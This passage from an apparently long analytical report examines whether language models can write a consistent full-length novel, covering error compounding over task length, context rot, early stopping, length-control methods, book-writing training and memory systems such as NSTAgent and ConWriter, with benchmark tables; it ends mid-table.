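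This makes a large difference at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a constant risk gives a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes, while a k of 0.6 gives about 2 minutes. METR uses another curve that fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. The data aren't enough to show which curve is right, so nobody knows how long a task these agents can complete almost every time.

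Zhao shows that these curves also can't reveal whether the risk falls during a task. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the rest have a half-life of 8 hours. An agent would succeed at 58% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant risk, success at two hours would be the square of 58%, or 34%. The risk appears to fall with task length, although it is constant within each task.

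Tasks do differ this much in practice. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Repeated attempts can help show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. In the example above, the chance that two separate attempts at a one-hour task both succeed is 45%, the same as the chance that one attempt at a two-hour task succeeds. This match holds for any mixture of tasks with constant risks. In METR's newer data, however, Zhao found that the chance of succeeding twice at a one-hour task typically matched the chance of succeeding once at a task of about 1.6 hours, which suggests that the risk rises during a task.

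This result is also uncertain. It was much weaker when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, and it depends on the assumption that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao's own experiment with the lists shows this assumption can fail. So there is no good evidence yet that agents become more reliable as a task goes on, and only conditional evidence that they become less reliable.

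### When the exponential model fits

The exponential model works best when a task consists of many similar steps, every step has to be right, and nothing checks the work before the end. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) recorded 10,664 attempts by AI agents at tasks of varying length. Exponential decay fit success rates better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then failed abruptly, so their results on short tasks would have been little help in predicting the failures.

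The compounding-error model doesn't hold when a system can detect a wrong step and try again. If every line of Alpöge and Claude's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis had needed to be right the first time, a 50% chance of success would have required fewer than one bad line in 24 million. The proof didn't need that accuracy because the Lean checker could reject a faulty step before anything else relied on it.

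A novel falls between these cases. Readers forgive many errors, and an author can fix others in revision, but no program can reliably find all the ones that matter. The rate of repair may therefore stay low even if the model could easily rewrite any passage that someone pointed out.

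## How much text can a model take in, and how much can it write in one go?

The leading models can take in about seven 100,000-word novels at once, and their official limits would let them write almost a whole novel in a single response. In practice, models tend to lose track of a plot well before they reach their input limit, and some recent ones usually miss the target when asked to write just 10,000 words. A model also has to use earlier text to keep a long response consistent. For example, if chapter 2 says a character is an only child, the model must still be able to use that chapter to avoid giving the character a sister in chapter 9.

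### The official limits

Providers publish the size of each model's context window and the maximum number of tokens the model can write in one response. The last column of this table is based on an assumed 1.3 tokens per word.

| Model | Context window or input limit | Longest response | Longest response in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,000,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 98,000 |
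| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 98,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,048,576 tokens | 65,536 tokens | 50,000 |

The Claude figures come from Anthropic's *Models overview*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that at most 922,000 tokens of the window can be input. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* describes a model from 2025, but CometAPI, which sells access to AI models, reports that the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash has the same limits.

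*War and Peace* has roughly 580,000 words in English, or about 750,000 tokens, and would fit into any of these windows. A 100,000-word novel of 130,000 tokens is slightly too long for a model to write in a single response, though this depends on the ratio of words to tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with 60 to 80 English words, so 128,000 tokens could be anything from 77,000 to 102,000 words.

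These are practical limits, and providers have raised them quickly. Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, has a window of 200,000 tokens and can write 32,000 at once. Anthropic has since raised those limits to 1 million and 128,000 tokens. A test feature has let some Claude models write 300,000 tokens when users submit requests in batches. The official limits therefore hardly prevent a model from writing a novel in one go any more.

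### Why effective context is shorter than the window

A model's effective context is the length of text over which it still answers reliably. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) warns that a model that accepts long inputs does not necessarily use them well. Anthropic tells its customers that accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows, an effect known as context rot. The name comes from Chroma, which makes search software for AI. According to hamel.dev's *P6*, an annotated talk about the research, Chroma tested 18 leading models and found that all became less reliable with longer inputs.

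The decline is partly due to the length of the text, not only to harder questions. The online lesson *why long context fails* describes a comparison in which models answered the same question from a long text and from a condensed version, both of which contained the answer. The models scored higher with the condensed version.

One likely cause is that training includes few long texts. Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2025), in *Too Long, Didn't Model*, note that developers often pretrain models on passages of 4,096 tokens and extend them to longer texts afterwards. Chapters in the novels they studied averaged 3,696 tokens, so such a passage is about one chapter long. A model trained this way gets much more practice at connecting sentences within a chapter than at connecting chapter 30 to chapter 2. Longer passages take much more computation because attention compares every pair of tokens.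 A 130,000-token novel is about 32 times as long as a 4,096-token passage but needs about 1,000 times as many comparisons.

Attention can also become diluted. Softmax attention gives every visible token some weight, so irrelevant tokens compete with the relevant one. Suppose that one token in a text of n tokens is relevant and its matching score is s points higher than that of all the others. Its share of the attention is then

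e^s / (e^s + n − 1)

With s = 10, the relevant token gets 96% of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens, 14% in a novel of 130,000 and 2% in a text of a million. A model can offset this dilution by scoring relevant tokens higher. Raising s from 10 to about 15 would restore the 96% for the novel. Training can therefore reduce dilution, and dilution may not be the main problem. In the row puzzles of Guo and colleagues, it accounted for only about a tenth of the rise in errors.

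The example also makes the task look easier than it is, because it assumes that all the other tokens are equally irrelevant. Real texts contain distractors, which are passages that resemble the right one, and longer texts usually contain more of them. If the heroine of a novel moves house six times, the book contains six wrong answers to the question of where she lives now, and each matches the question about as well as the right answer does.

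### Finding a fact and following a plot

The traditional test of long inputs is the needle in a haystack. Researchers insert an unrelated sentence, such as one containing a secret code, into a long text and ask the model to retrieve it. This is close to the easiest possible task for attention, because the question shares words with the inserted sentence, nothing else in the text looks similar, and one successful lookup is enough.

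Questions about a plot are harder in all these respects. Suppose a reader wants to know which characters know by chapter 20 that a will is forged. No sentence lists them, so the reader has to work out who was in the room when the lawyer confessed, who overheard, whom they told and who was lying. If this takes ten lookups and each succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. Later chapters can also change what earlier ones meant, for example by revealing that the lawyer invented the confession.

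Fiction.liveBench is a test made up of such questions. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it has 36 questions about 30 stories from Fiction.live, a site where people write and share fiction. To answer them, a model has to understand what characters know, keep events in order and infer what the text only implies. Each story comes in several lengths, from a version cut almost as short as the key details allow up to the original. If a model answers correctly from the short version but not from the long one, the length of the text probably caused the error.

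*Attention Flows* (2026) compares human and model summaries of novels and finds that they differ systematically in style and in how they relate to the book's content. A model that can find any sentence in a novel may therefore still differ from human readers in which parts it treats as important, and a needle test would not detect this.

Even a good score on plot questions would overstate how well a model can use the earlier parts of a book while writing it, because the question indicates what to look for. When a model writing chapter 9 is about to mention a sister, it has to detect without a hint that the family was described earlier and that the new sentence might conflict with that description.

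### Results on whole novels

Hamilton and colleagues tested seven models released in early 2025 on 40 public-domain novels, ten in each of four length ranges. The models had to summarize each book in one sentence per chapter, give the last known location of every character, and estimate how much time passes in the story. The researchers concluded that no model had a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, about half of a 100,000-word novel.

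Paying people to annotate 40 novels would have been expensive, so the researchers compared each model's answers about the whole book with answers the same model had given chapter by chapter. A score of 1 means that the two agree completely. These are the results for GPT-4.1, which was the most consistent of the seven:

| Task | Novels under 32,000 tokens | Novels over 128,000 tokens | Random pairs of answers |
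|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Characters' locations | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Time passed | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

GPT-4.1's summaries did not get worse, and those of Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely did. The score for DeepSeek V3's summaries fell from 0.75 to 0.30, close to the random score. The headline figure of 64,000 tokens does not show these differences between models.

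The other two tasks are hard to interpret. Location scores were low even for short books, perhaps because the models lost track of people within 32,000 tokens, or because the two methods produced lists that differed for trivial reasons. On the time task, models did equally well when Hamilton and colleagues gave them only the title and author, so the task can hardly have measured reading. None of the models used a chain of thought, and to keep the comparison fair, the researchers switched it off in the one model that offered it. The results are best seen as showing what models could do in early 2025 when they had to answer immediately.

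Later tests give a more mixed picture. *SagaScale* (2026) asked 12 models questions about novels that averaged more than 250,000 tokens in English. Most of the models struggled, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did well. The study also found that giving a model the whole book sometimes worked much better than giving it only passages selected by a search program. So the window is useful despite context rot, at least when the alternative is a search that may miss the relevant passage. However, the questions came from sources such as Wikipedia pages, so the models may have known some of the answers from training.

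Models have also become much better at coping with distractors. In one test, a model must retrieve a particular one of eight similar passages hidden in a long text. Unblocked, a software company, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this 18.5% of the time at a million tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6, released less than five months later, did it 76% of the time. For comparison, leading models find a single needle about 90% of the time at this length. Such fast improvement between the two models would be surprising if the transformer architecture had held the older one back.

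Models' ability to keep track of changes seems to be improving more slowly. Even Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 models failed the harder tracking problems from the section on transformers once the input was long enough.

In *NarrativeWorldBench*, Mann, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested models on long audio dramas. They gave models the opening episodes of a series and a plan for a much later scene, and asked them to write the later episode. A score between 0 and 1 measured how well its plot beats, such as a catalyst or a moment when all seems lost, matched the expected ones. GPT-5's score fell from 0.93 when the episode was 10 ahead to 0.73 when it was 200 ahead. This decline is not purely an effect of length, because the models never saw the episodes in between and had to guess what had happened in them. A human writer would presumably also do worse at 200 episodes than at 10. The researchers'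 own model fell only from 0.89 to 0.84, but it had trained on serialized fiction, and most of the researchers work for Pocket FM, an audio drama company.

### Why models stop writing too soon

A model ends its response by generating a special end marker as the next token, and training determines when it does so. If nearly all the answers in its training examples end within 2,000 words, it will probably stop by about that length, even when the user asks for more.

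The LongWriter project found in 2024 that models of the time could read more than 100,000 tokens but rarely wrote more than about 2,000 words. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recounts LongWriter's explanation that the examples used for fine-tuning contained few long answers. Output length followed the length of those examples, so the obstacle was the data and not the architecture.

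Even a small probability of stopping at each token makes a model unlikely to write a whole book. If a model gave the end marker a probability of one in 10,000 at every token, it would write 10,000 tokens on average and reach 130,000 about twice in a million attempts. This is the same arithmetic as in LeCun's argument, with stopping in place of errors. The lengths would also vary widely, with a standard deviation about equal to their average.

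LongWriter generated the missing examples with a program that had a model plan a long text and write it piece by piece. It then fine-tuned models on the assembled texts, with the aim of getting them to write more than 10,000 words in one go.

LongWriter-Zero, a later project, used reinforcement learning instead, so nobody had to supply long examples first. The result no longer depends on the length of existing answers, but it does depend on how developers score the model's attempts, and the quality of a long story is harder to score than its word count. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, doubt that longer training alone will lead to novels, because good examples of that length are extremely scarce and the computation needed for training rises with the square of the length.

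### Unstable length

He and colleagues measured how much a model's output length varies when it receives the same request five times. Their test, VOLTBench, asks for stories, diaries, code and other texts with 5 to 500 sections. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the numbers describe an earlier generation. On a story with 100 sections and a target of about 20,000 words, the results included these:

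| Model | Average words | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,198 | 8.6% |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45.4% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output length varied the least because it consistently wrote almost nothing. LongWriter-8B wrote by far the most, but its output length varied widely and its longer texts often consisted of repetition. No model completed a request for more than 50 sections. Some stopped early with a polite remark, such as hoping the sections were helpful. Others wrote the first few sections and then skipped to the last.

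The researchers also recorded how much attention two small models paid to the instructions while writing. Normally it rose briefly at the start of each section, perhaps because the model was retrieving what came next. In one model, it fell to almost nothing after about 1,500 tokens, and the text became repetitive. In the other, it spiked unusually high just before the model skipped to the end. He and colleagues call this only a correlation, since a model may also attend less to the instructions after it has already gone wrong.

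Their remedy changes how a program picks tokens and needs no further training. The program blocks the end marker until the last section, along with phrases that typically come before the model stops early. When a section reaches its target length, the program waits for the end of a sentence and then makes the next section's title much more likely. If no sentence ends within about 100 tokens, it forces the title anyway.

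With this method, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 15,651 words on average, 35 times as many as without it. The standard deviation fell only from 17% to 14% of the average. He et al. report a 148% increase in length over the base model and a 69% reduction in volatility, but those percentages actually compare the method with LongWriter-8B.

This is strong evidence that the early stopping was a practical limit. With the same weights, the model went from writing 445 words to writing 15,651 after a few rules were added about which tokens to allow. An LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's text, rated the long stories as highly as the short ones. But the method only makes a model keep writing and start each section on time, and doesn't help it connect later sections to earlier ones.

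Newer models are better at reaching a given length but still unreliable. Wan and Chen asked for 10,000-word stories in a single call and accepted those within 20% of the target. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 74% of first attempts and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 21%. A 10,000-word story is about 13,000 tokens, a tenth of the leading models' output limit, so the limit did not cause these failures.

On average, an accepted story took 1.3 calls with GPT-5.6 Luna and 1.9 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If every attempt by DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a 21% chance of being accepted, it would have needed nearly five calls. Its later attempts must have succeeded much more often than its first ones, which suggests that missing the length is fairly easy to correct. Writing one chapter per call also avoids most of the problem, but each call then needs some way to get information about the other chapters.

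### Training on whole books

Published novels are the obvious source of long examples, but a novel doesn't come with the request and the planning that led to it. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, reconstruct both from the finished book. They used about 6,000 public-domain books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and had language models process each one from the bottom up:

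1. A model divides each chapter into scenes and rates every scene from 0 to 100 on seven features, including action, dialogue and pacing.
2. It summarizes each scene in short bullet points, using the ratings as a guide to what the scene is for.
3. It combines the scene summaries into a summary of the chapter, with notes on its characters and style.
4. It combines the chapter summaries into a plan of the whole book, with story arcs, character profiles, the rules of the fictional world and a description of the prose.
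5. It writes a request that a user might have typed to get such a book.

Training then runs in the opposite direction, with the model receiving the request and learning to produce the book plan, the first chapter, and then a plan and the full text for each later chapter. It learns from machine-written plans and the original author's own chapters.

The plans work like a chain of thought for fiction. A model trained on a novel without them has to predict a betrayal in chapter 30 from hints scattered over hundreds of pages. If a chapter plan mentions the betrayal, the model only has to learn how to write the scene. Because the plan comes from the finished book, it also fits all later events, which an author's early notes seldom do.

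Not all the examples are as long as this novel. The request, plans and book together averaged about 107,000 tokens, and the book made up 60% of that, or about 50,000 words. The researchers trained Ministral 3 14B, a model with 14 billion weights, on sequences of up to 262,144 tokens and cut off anything beyond that. They chose a version that hadn't been trained as an assistant, because assistants learn to be honest and explain things clearly, while fiction needs characters who lie and narrators who hold information back.

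### How the researchers compared it with frontier models

Zierstek and colleagues say that their model writes better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They compared only first chapters, written in response to 360 requests, and mostly only the first twelve paragraphs of each. No human readers took part. The researchers think language models cannot tell good writing from bad, so they used one, Gemma 4 31B, only to identify elements such as goals, obstacles and open questions. They then applied fixed rules to decide whether a chapter passed each of seven tests based on theories of narrative.

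The table shows the share of chapters that passed. The last column gives the best result among DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, three models with downloadable weights.

| Test | New model | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup becomes a live problem | 34.4% | 18.9% | 22.8% | 43.7% |
| Same goal stays active | 31.4% | 18.6% | 37.8% | 44.0% |
| Blocked goal triggers a response | 74.0% | 25.3% | 51.4% | 63.8% |
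| Mystery remains unresolved | 32.3% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 15.9% |
| Initial situation is clear | 80.3% | 78.6% | 86.9% | 94.2% |
| Viewpoint stays under control | 88.5% | 86.9% | 91.7% | 93.1% |
| Exposition meets a local need | 15.8% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 14.2% |

The new model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven tests and Claude Opus 4.8 on four, but it ranked first among all six models on only three. Its clearest lead was in leaving a mystery open, which fits the idea that assistants explain too readily.

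I don't think these results establish that its writing is better. The tests check whether a chapter has certain features, and a dull chapter can have all of them. Some of the rules are rather arbitrary. To pass the test for an active goal, a chapter must spread the goal, an early obstacle or attempt, and later actions over at least three paragraphs. A chapter that introduces the goal and the obstacle in one paragraph and returns to them once would fail. The full results include no published novels, so we don't know whether good authors would pass more often than the models did. The researchers also work for Pageshift Entertainment, the company that made the model.

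Their results on longer texts, which are more relevant to a novel, are worse. They scored how closely each chapter followed its own plan, with 100% as the best possible rating. The first chapter scored 73%, the second 65% and the last one they evaluated 51%, with some chapters as low as 37%. Details also disappeared between the stages of planning. For original fiction, the book preview matched the user's request at 94%, but the book plan matched the preview at only 54%, and the first chapter matched the book plan at 39%.

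While the model wrote, roughly half of its attention typically went to earlier material. In a later chapter that the researchers examined, much of this attention still went to the plans, so attending to them was evidently not enough to make the model follow them.

Training on 6,000 books taught a model with 14 billion weights what a book looks like and how one begins. But its very long outputs eventually got stuck in repetition and never recovered, so it could not reliably produce complete books at the full length it had trained on. Zierstek and colleagues say later chapters were not consistent enough for reliable book-length writing.

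## Can a writing system keep a whole book consistent?

Writing systems can keep contradictions from becoming much more frequent as a story grows to 100,000 words, but many still remain. NSTAgent, one of the few systems with test results at that length, had about 7.2 reported contradictions per 10,000 words, which would mean about 72 in a 100,000-word novel. These counts come from LLM judges and vary greatly with the judge and its instructions, so they are useful for comparing systems within one study but aren't a reliable measure of how many mistakes a book contains.

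### Counting contradictions

ConStory-Bench, which Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Lost in Stories*, tests how often models contradict themselves. It has 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts give only a premise, while others supply an opening, an outline, or a beginning and an ending. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, then looks for contradictions in five categories, which contain 19 subtypes. These examples come from the study:

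| Category | Reported contradiction |
|---|---|
| Facts and details | A character's blue eyes later become emerald |
| Timeline and plot | A box of donated books has the label 1983, but the donation took place in the late 1970s |
| Characters | A hitchhiker has been travelling for a decade, then for about six years |
| World | An opera house is a forgotten ruin, then full of life |
| Style | The narration switches from the third person to "I" within a paragraph |

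The judge has to quote both passages, so a person can check its reports. The opera house report, for example, may be a false alarm, because the second passage seems to describe a night long before the building fell into ruin.

Longer stories offer more chances for error, so the benchmark uses the consistency error density (CED):

CED = contradictions / (words / 10,000)

A story of 8,000 words with two contradictions has a CED of 2.5, and a model's score is the average over its stories. GPT-5 and GPT-4o both averaged 0.09 contradictions per story, but GPT-5's stories averaged 9,050 words and GPT-4o's only 1,241. GPT-5 therefore had a CED of 0.113, compared with 0.711 for GPT-4o. GPT-5's CED was the lowest of all the models, well below Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.520.

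The number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to story length, though length predicted the number much better for some models than for others. Most models did worst when the prompt gave them only a premise. Errors were most common in facts and timelines. When a story contradicted itself about dates or geography, the two conflicting passages were typically about 30% of the story apart, or some 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story. For confusions of narrative perspective, the gap was only about 5%.

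Li, Guo and colleagues report that contradictions cluster between 40% and 60% of the way through a story. Their averages for individual subtypes are mostly earlier, between 34% and 49%. If the two conflicting passages fell at random points, the second would come two-thirds of the way through on average. Either models make fewer mistakes late in a story, or the judge misses more of them there.

The researchers also measured how uncertain two small Qwen models were about each next token. Uncertainty was higher in passages with errors than in the text as a whole, by 12% for one model and 19% for the other, and they suggest using this as a warning signal. But contradictions often involve names, dates and numbers, which are hard to predict even when they are right. A comparison with correct names and dates would be more informative.

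To test the judge, the researchers planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The judge found 55% of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found about 14% on average. This is a weak human baseline because the novelists earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days.

### What each kind of memory loses

A system that writes one chapter at a time needs some way to tell the model what happened earlier. An outline does this for the main plot, but the system usually finalizes it before writing begins, so it leaves out details the model adds later. If the model gives a detective a limp in chapter 4, for example, the detective may run upstairs in chapter 20.

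A rolling summary can include such details. After each chapter, the model rewrites the summary to cover the new events, then uses the new version to write the next chapter. But each rewrite can drop details. If each rewrite had a 99% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail would have only about a 68% chance of surviving 39 rewrites.

Wan and Chen found examples of this in stories by RollSum, their rolling-summary system. One story concerned a videotape that implants false memories in people born after 1990, so birth dates mattered to the plot. A Dr. Vale was born in 1961 in one chapter, "approximately 1963" in a later summary, and on 6 February 1963 near the end. In another story, a magic stone sang twice in early chapters. The summary changed the singing to humming and pulsing, and in a later chapter the stone was described as singing for the first time since an event that preceded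 those early chapters. The summary had no word limit and was already 2,644 words long, so the detail was lost through paraphrase, not lack of space.

Knowledge graphs store facts as separate links, such as "Emma – lives in – Paris", so a system can update one fact without rewriting the rest. Before each chapter, a program retrieves the links that match its people and places. It may miss a fact that matters for some other reason, and maintaining the graph takes a lot of computation. In Wan and Chen's tests, DOME, a system that uses a knowledge graph, made about 3,500 calls to a model for one 10,000-word story.

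Any of these memories can also confuse what is true in the story with what a character believes. Suppose an heir believes that a forged will is genuine. If the memory records the will as genuine, a later chapter may contradict the forger's confession. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) presents a system, NarraWorld, that stores facts about the world separately from each character's beliefs, and reports that this improves consistency.

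### How NSTAgent works

NSTAgent, which Wan and Chen released in September 2026, keeps a structured record of the story and lets the model consult earlier chapters. It needs no extra training. It works like this:

1. The model writes a premise of about 300 words and expands it into an outline with a title, a description and a target length for each chapter. A 100,000-word story has about 40 chapters. The system then freezes the outline.
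2. Before each chapter, the model receives the user's request, the whole outline and the current record, but none of the earlier prose.
3. It can open up to three earlier chapters and run up to five keyword searches, each of which returns up to eight short passages.
4. It writes the chapter. A program counts the words and sends the chapter back if it misses the target by more than 20%.
5. It can correct up to three passages in the new chapter or earlier ones.
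6. It updates the record once and moves on.

The record has three parts. Character states give each person's location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition, and a new entry replaces the old one. Past events are those that the outline doesn't mention but that may matter later. Unresolved promises include planted clues, open questions and threatened confrontations, and the model removes each one once the story resolves it.

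At the end of one 110,700-word story, NSTAgent's record contained 17 characters, 153 past events and six unresolved promises. It was about 18,500 words long, a sixth of the story's length. Unlike a rolling summary, the record changes only where the model edits it. In the videotape story, Dr. Vale's entry listed her birth year as 1969 when she stated it, and every later version kept that year.

### Why judges undercount in long stories

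An LLM judge that reads a whole book reports a smaller share of its contradictions. Wan and Chen noticed this when they had complete stories by an earlier version of NSTAgent judged in one go:

| Story length | Contradictions reported per story | Per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 words | 3.7 | 1.78 |
| 50,000 words | 6.8 | 1.32 |
| 100,000 words | 9.3 | 0.91 |

Wan and Chen's explanation for these figures is that the judge can't list every contradiction in such a long text. This is much more plausible than the face-value reading, that longer stories are more consistent.

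They solve this by having the judge search a window of about the same size in every story. They insert a marker before roughly the last 10,000 words, which is the last four chapters of a 100,000-word story. The judge still reads everything before the marker, but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages comes after it. If chapter 39 gives a character the wrong birthplace, the judge can cite chapter 2 as evidence.

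This works only if the judge can detect contradictions between passages that are far apart. To test this, Wan and Chen planted 120 pairs of conflicting statements in stories of different lengths, with up to 101,000 words between the two statements. Their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, detected 119 of the conflicts and put them in the right category. In an earlier test with a weaker judge, detection fell from 93% in shorter stories to 53% in longer ones.

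The planted contradictions were explicit and easy to spot, so the test does not show how many subtle ones the judge misses. Wan and Chen also planted 24 pairs of statements that agreed with each other, and the judge wrongly reported a quarter of them as contradictions of the type under test. It filed each real planted contradiction under an average of about four subtypes, so a single mistake could count several times.

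### Results from 10,000 to 100,000 words

Wan and Chen compared NSTAgent with RollSum using two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. Both systems followed the same outlines. There were 100 prompts at each length except 100,000 words, where there were 50. The table gives reported contradictions per 10,000 words:

| Target length | DeepSeek, NSTAgent | DeepSeek, RollSum | Luna, NSTAgent | Luna, RollSum |
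|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 6.4 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| 20,000 words | 8.4 | 10.9 | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| 50,000 words | 8.9 | 11.5 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| 100,000 words | 7.2 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 |

At 100,000 words, NSTAgent produced 39% fewer contradictions than RollSum with DeepSeek and 23% fewer with Luna. Each comparison used the same model weights, so at least this part of the problem is a practical limit that better memory can ease. At 10,000 words with Luna, the two systems did equally well, probably because a good model's summary can hold most of what matters in a short story.

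Even with RollSum, error density rose by only 29% with DeepSeek and 41% with Luna as the stories became ten times as long. LeCun's formula correctly predicts that a flawless book is very unlikely at these error rates, but there is no sign of errors multiplying to the point where the story becomes incoherent.

NSTAgent helped most with facts that its character states record. With DeepSeek at 100,000 words, its rate of confused names was a quarter of RollSum's, and its rates of changed appearances and contradictory memories were about half of RollSum's. The list of unresolved promises, which is meant to prevent abandoned plot elements, was less successful. With Luna, the rate of abandoned plot elements was 1.90, compared with 1.94 for RollSum.

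Wan and Chen also report slightly better writing quality, such as 9.20 out of 10 against 8.96 with DeepSeek at 100,000 words. These scores are weak evidence because they come from an LLM judge. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared such judges with human experts on texts averaging about 9,250 tokens. When choosing the better of two pieces of creative writing, the judges agreed with the experts only 51% to 64% of the time, while guessing would give about 50%. A list of criteria hardly helped most models. Reports of contradictions are easier to trust, because the judge has to quote the evidence.

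### How many contradictions would a novel contain?

If the density of 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words held throughout a 100,000-word novel, the judge would report about 72. But it scored only the last 10,000 words or so, and the first chapters may contain fewer errors because they have less earlier text to contradict.

The figure of 72 also overcounts abandoned plot elements. The judge looked for these in the whole book, but the formula divides their number by the length of the window. With DeepSeek, the judge reported about one per book, which the simple calculation turns into eight or nine. Counting each one once gives about 65 contradictions with DeepSeek and 55 with Luna.

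The number of separate mistakes is probably smaller still. If each natural contradiction also appeared under four subtypes, 65 reports would correspond to about 16 mistakes, and some of those would be false alarms. But the judge may also have missed many subtle contradictions. No human reader has checked one of these books carefully enough to settle the number.

### Which parts of NSTAgent help?

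Wan and Chen removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed, using DeepSeek and 20,000-word stories:

| Version | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Chapters opened and searches per story |
|---|---|---|
| Full NSTAgent | 8.4 | 31 |
| Without the record | 9.4 | 53 |
| Without looking up or correcting earlier text | 9.8 | None |
| RollSum | 10.9 | None |

Without the record, the model consulted earlier chapters far more often but still made more mistakes, especially in timelines and plot threads. When it couldn't consult earlier chapters, it made more mistakes in timelines and factual details, where exact wording often matters.

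Wan and Chen conclude that most of the benefit comes from the record. One of their reasons is that Luna also improved, although it hardly ever searched. But with DeepSeek, removing the lookup tools did at least as much damage as removing the record, and the difference is too small to rank them.

NSTAgent almost never used its ability to correct text, making about two corrections per 100,000-word story with DeepSeek and one in every ten stories with Luna. In terms of the error-and-repair model from the section on compounding errors, NSTAgent introduces errors less often but repairs very few of them.

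Relying on a record can make a story less consistent when the record is wrong. In one horror story, the first chapter named a bishop Armitage, but a later chapter called him Haldane. The model entered the new name in the record and used it from then on. The judge reported 15 contradictions in this story and 6 in RollSum's version. NSTAgent doesn't check new entries against earlier chapters, and Wan and Chen suggest adding such a step.

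Training the model to use the record may also help. Wan and Chen trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with reinforcement learning that rewarded consistent chapters, good prose and accurate updates. On 10,000-word stories, its error density fell from 15.6 to 12.1. This result comes from a single training run, tested on only 20 prompts.

### Cost and a missing comparison

A 100,000-word story cost an average of $1.32 with NSTAgent and $1.39 with RollSum, both using DeepSeek-V4-Flash at off-peak prices. NSTAgent sent the model 7.5 million tokens per story because it resends the record at every step. The provider had already processed about 60% of these tokens, so it charged much less for them. At full price, the story would have cost $2.28. Computing cost is therefore hardly an obstacle to writing books this way, and much more checking would be affordable.

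The study does not test the most obvious alternative, putting all the earlier chapters into the prompt, where they would easily fit. With 40 chapters of 3,250 tokens and one call per chapter, the earlier chapters would add up to about 2.5 million input tokens over the whole book, a third of what NSTAgent used. The model might still overlook details in such long prompts. But without this comparison, the results show only that NSTAgent's record is better than a rolling summary, not whether it is better than the full text.

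### Checking every scene

ConWriter, a system by Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), does more to repair inconsistencies. Before each scene, it works out what must already be true, what the scene must change and what must not happen. For example, if a lawyer burns a will, the lawyer must have the will beforehand, the will must be gone afterwards, and the heir must not find out yet. The system checks the finished scene against these conditions and rewrites only the sentences that break them. It updates the memory only after the scene passes.

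The researchers tested ConWriter on 20 ConStory-Bench prompts with the original judge, o4-mini. For stories of at least 12,000 words, it reduced the CED of all three models:

| Model | Written directly | With ConWriter |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.08 | 0.03 |

These differences come from very few contradictions. DeepSeek made about 16 in 20 stories without ConWriter and about 8 with it, while GPT-5.4-nano made only about two without it. GPT-5 scored 0.20 writing directly, so switching from DeepSeek to GPT-5 helped more than adding ConWriter to DeepSeek.

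ConWriter's advantage over direct writing also shrank with length. With DeepSeek, its error density was 87% lower than direct writing's at 3,000 words but only 51% lower at 12,000. The study reports no results for longer stories, so it doesn't show whether the advantage would last for a whole novel.

Without its memory of past events, ConWriter's error density at 3,000 words rose from 0.13 to 0.75, and without its checks it rose to 0.68. But these versions also wrote about twice as much as the full system, so length may explain part of the increase.

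ConWriter did not work reliably with GPT-5 at 6,000 or 12,000 words. After many corrections, GPT-5 sometimes failed to fix the reported errors, or fixed them but missed the required length. In a sample of five prompts, ConWriter also used about eight times as many tokens as direct writing with DeepSeek.

### Why do the figures differ so much?

At GPT-5's original density of 0.113, a novel would contain about one contradiction. Wan and Chen's results imply dozens, even for newer models. ConWriter's tests help explain the gap because they used the original judge on a model that Wan and Chen also tested.

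| Test | CED | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in the original study | 0.113 | |
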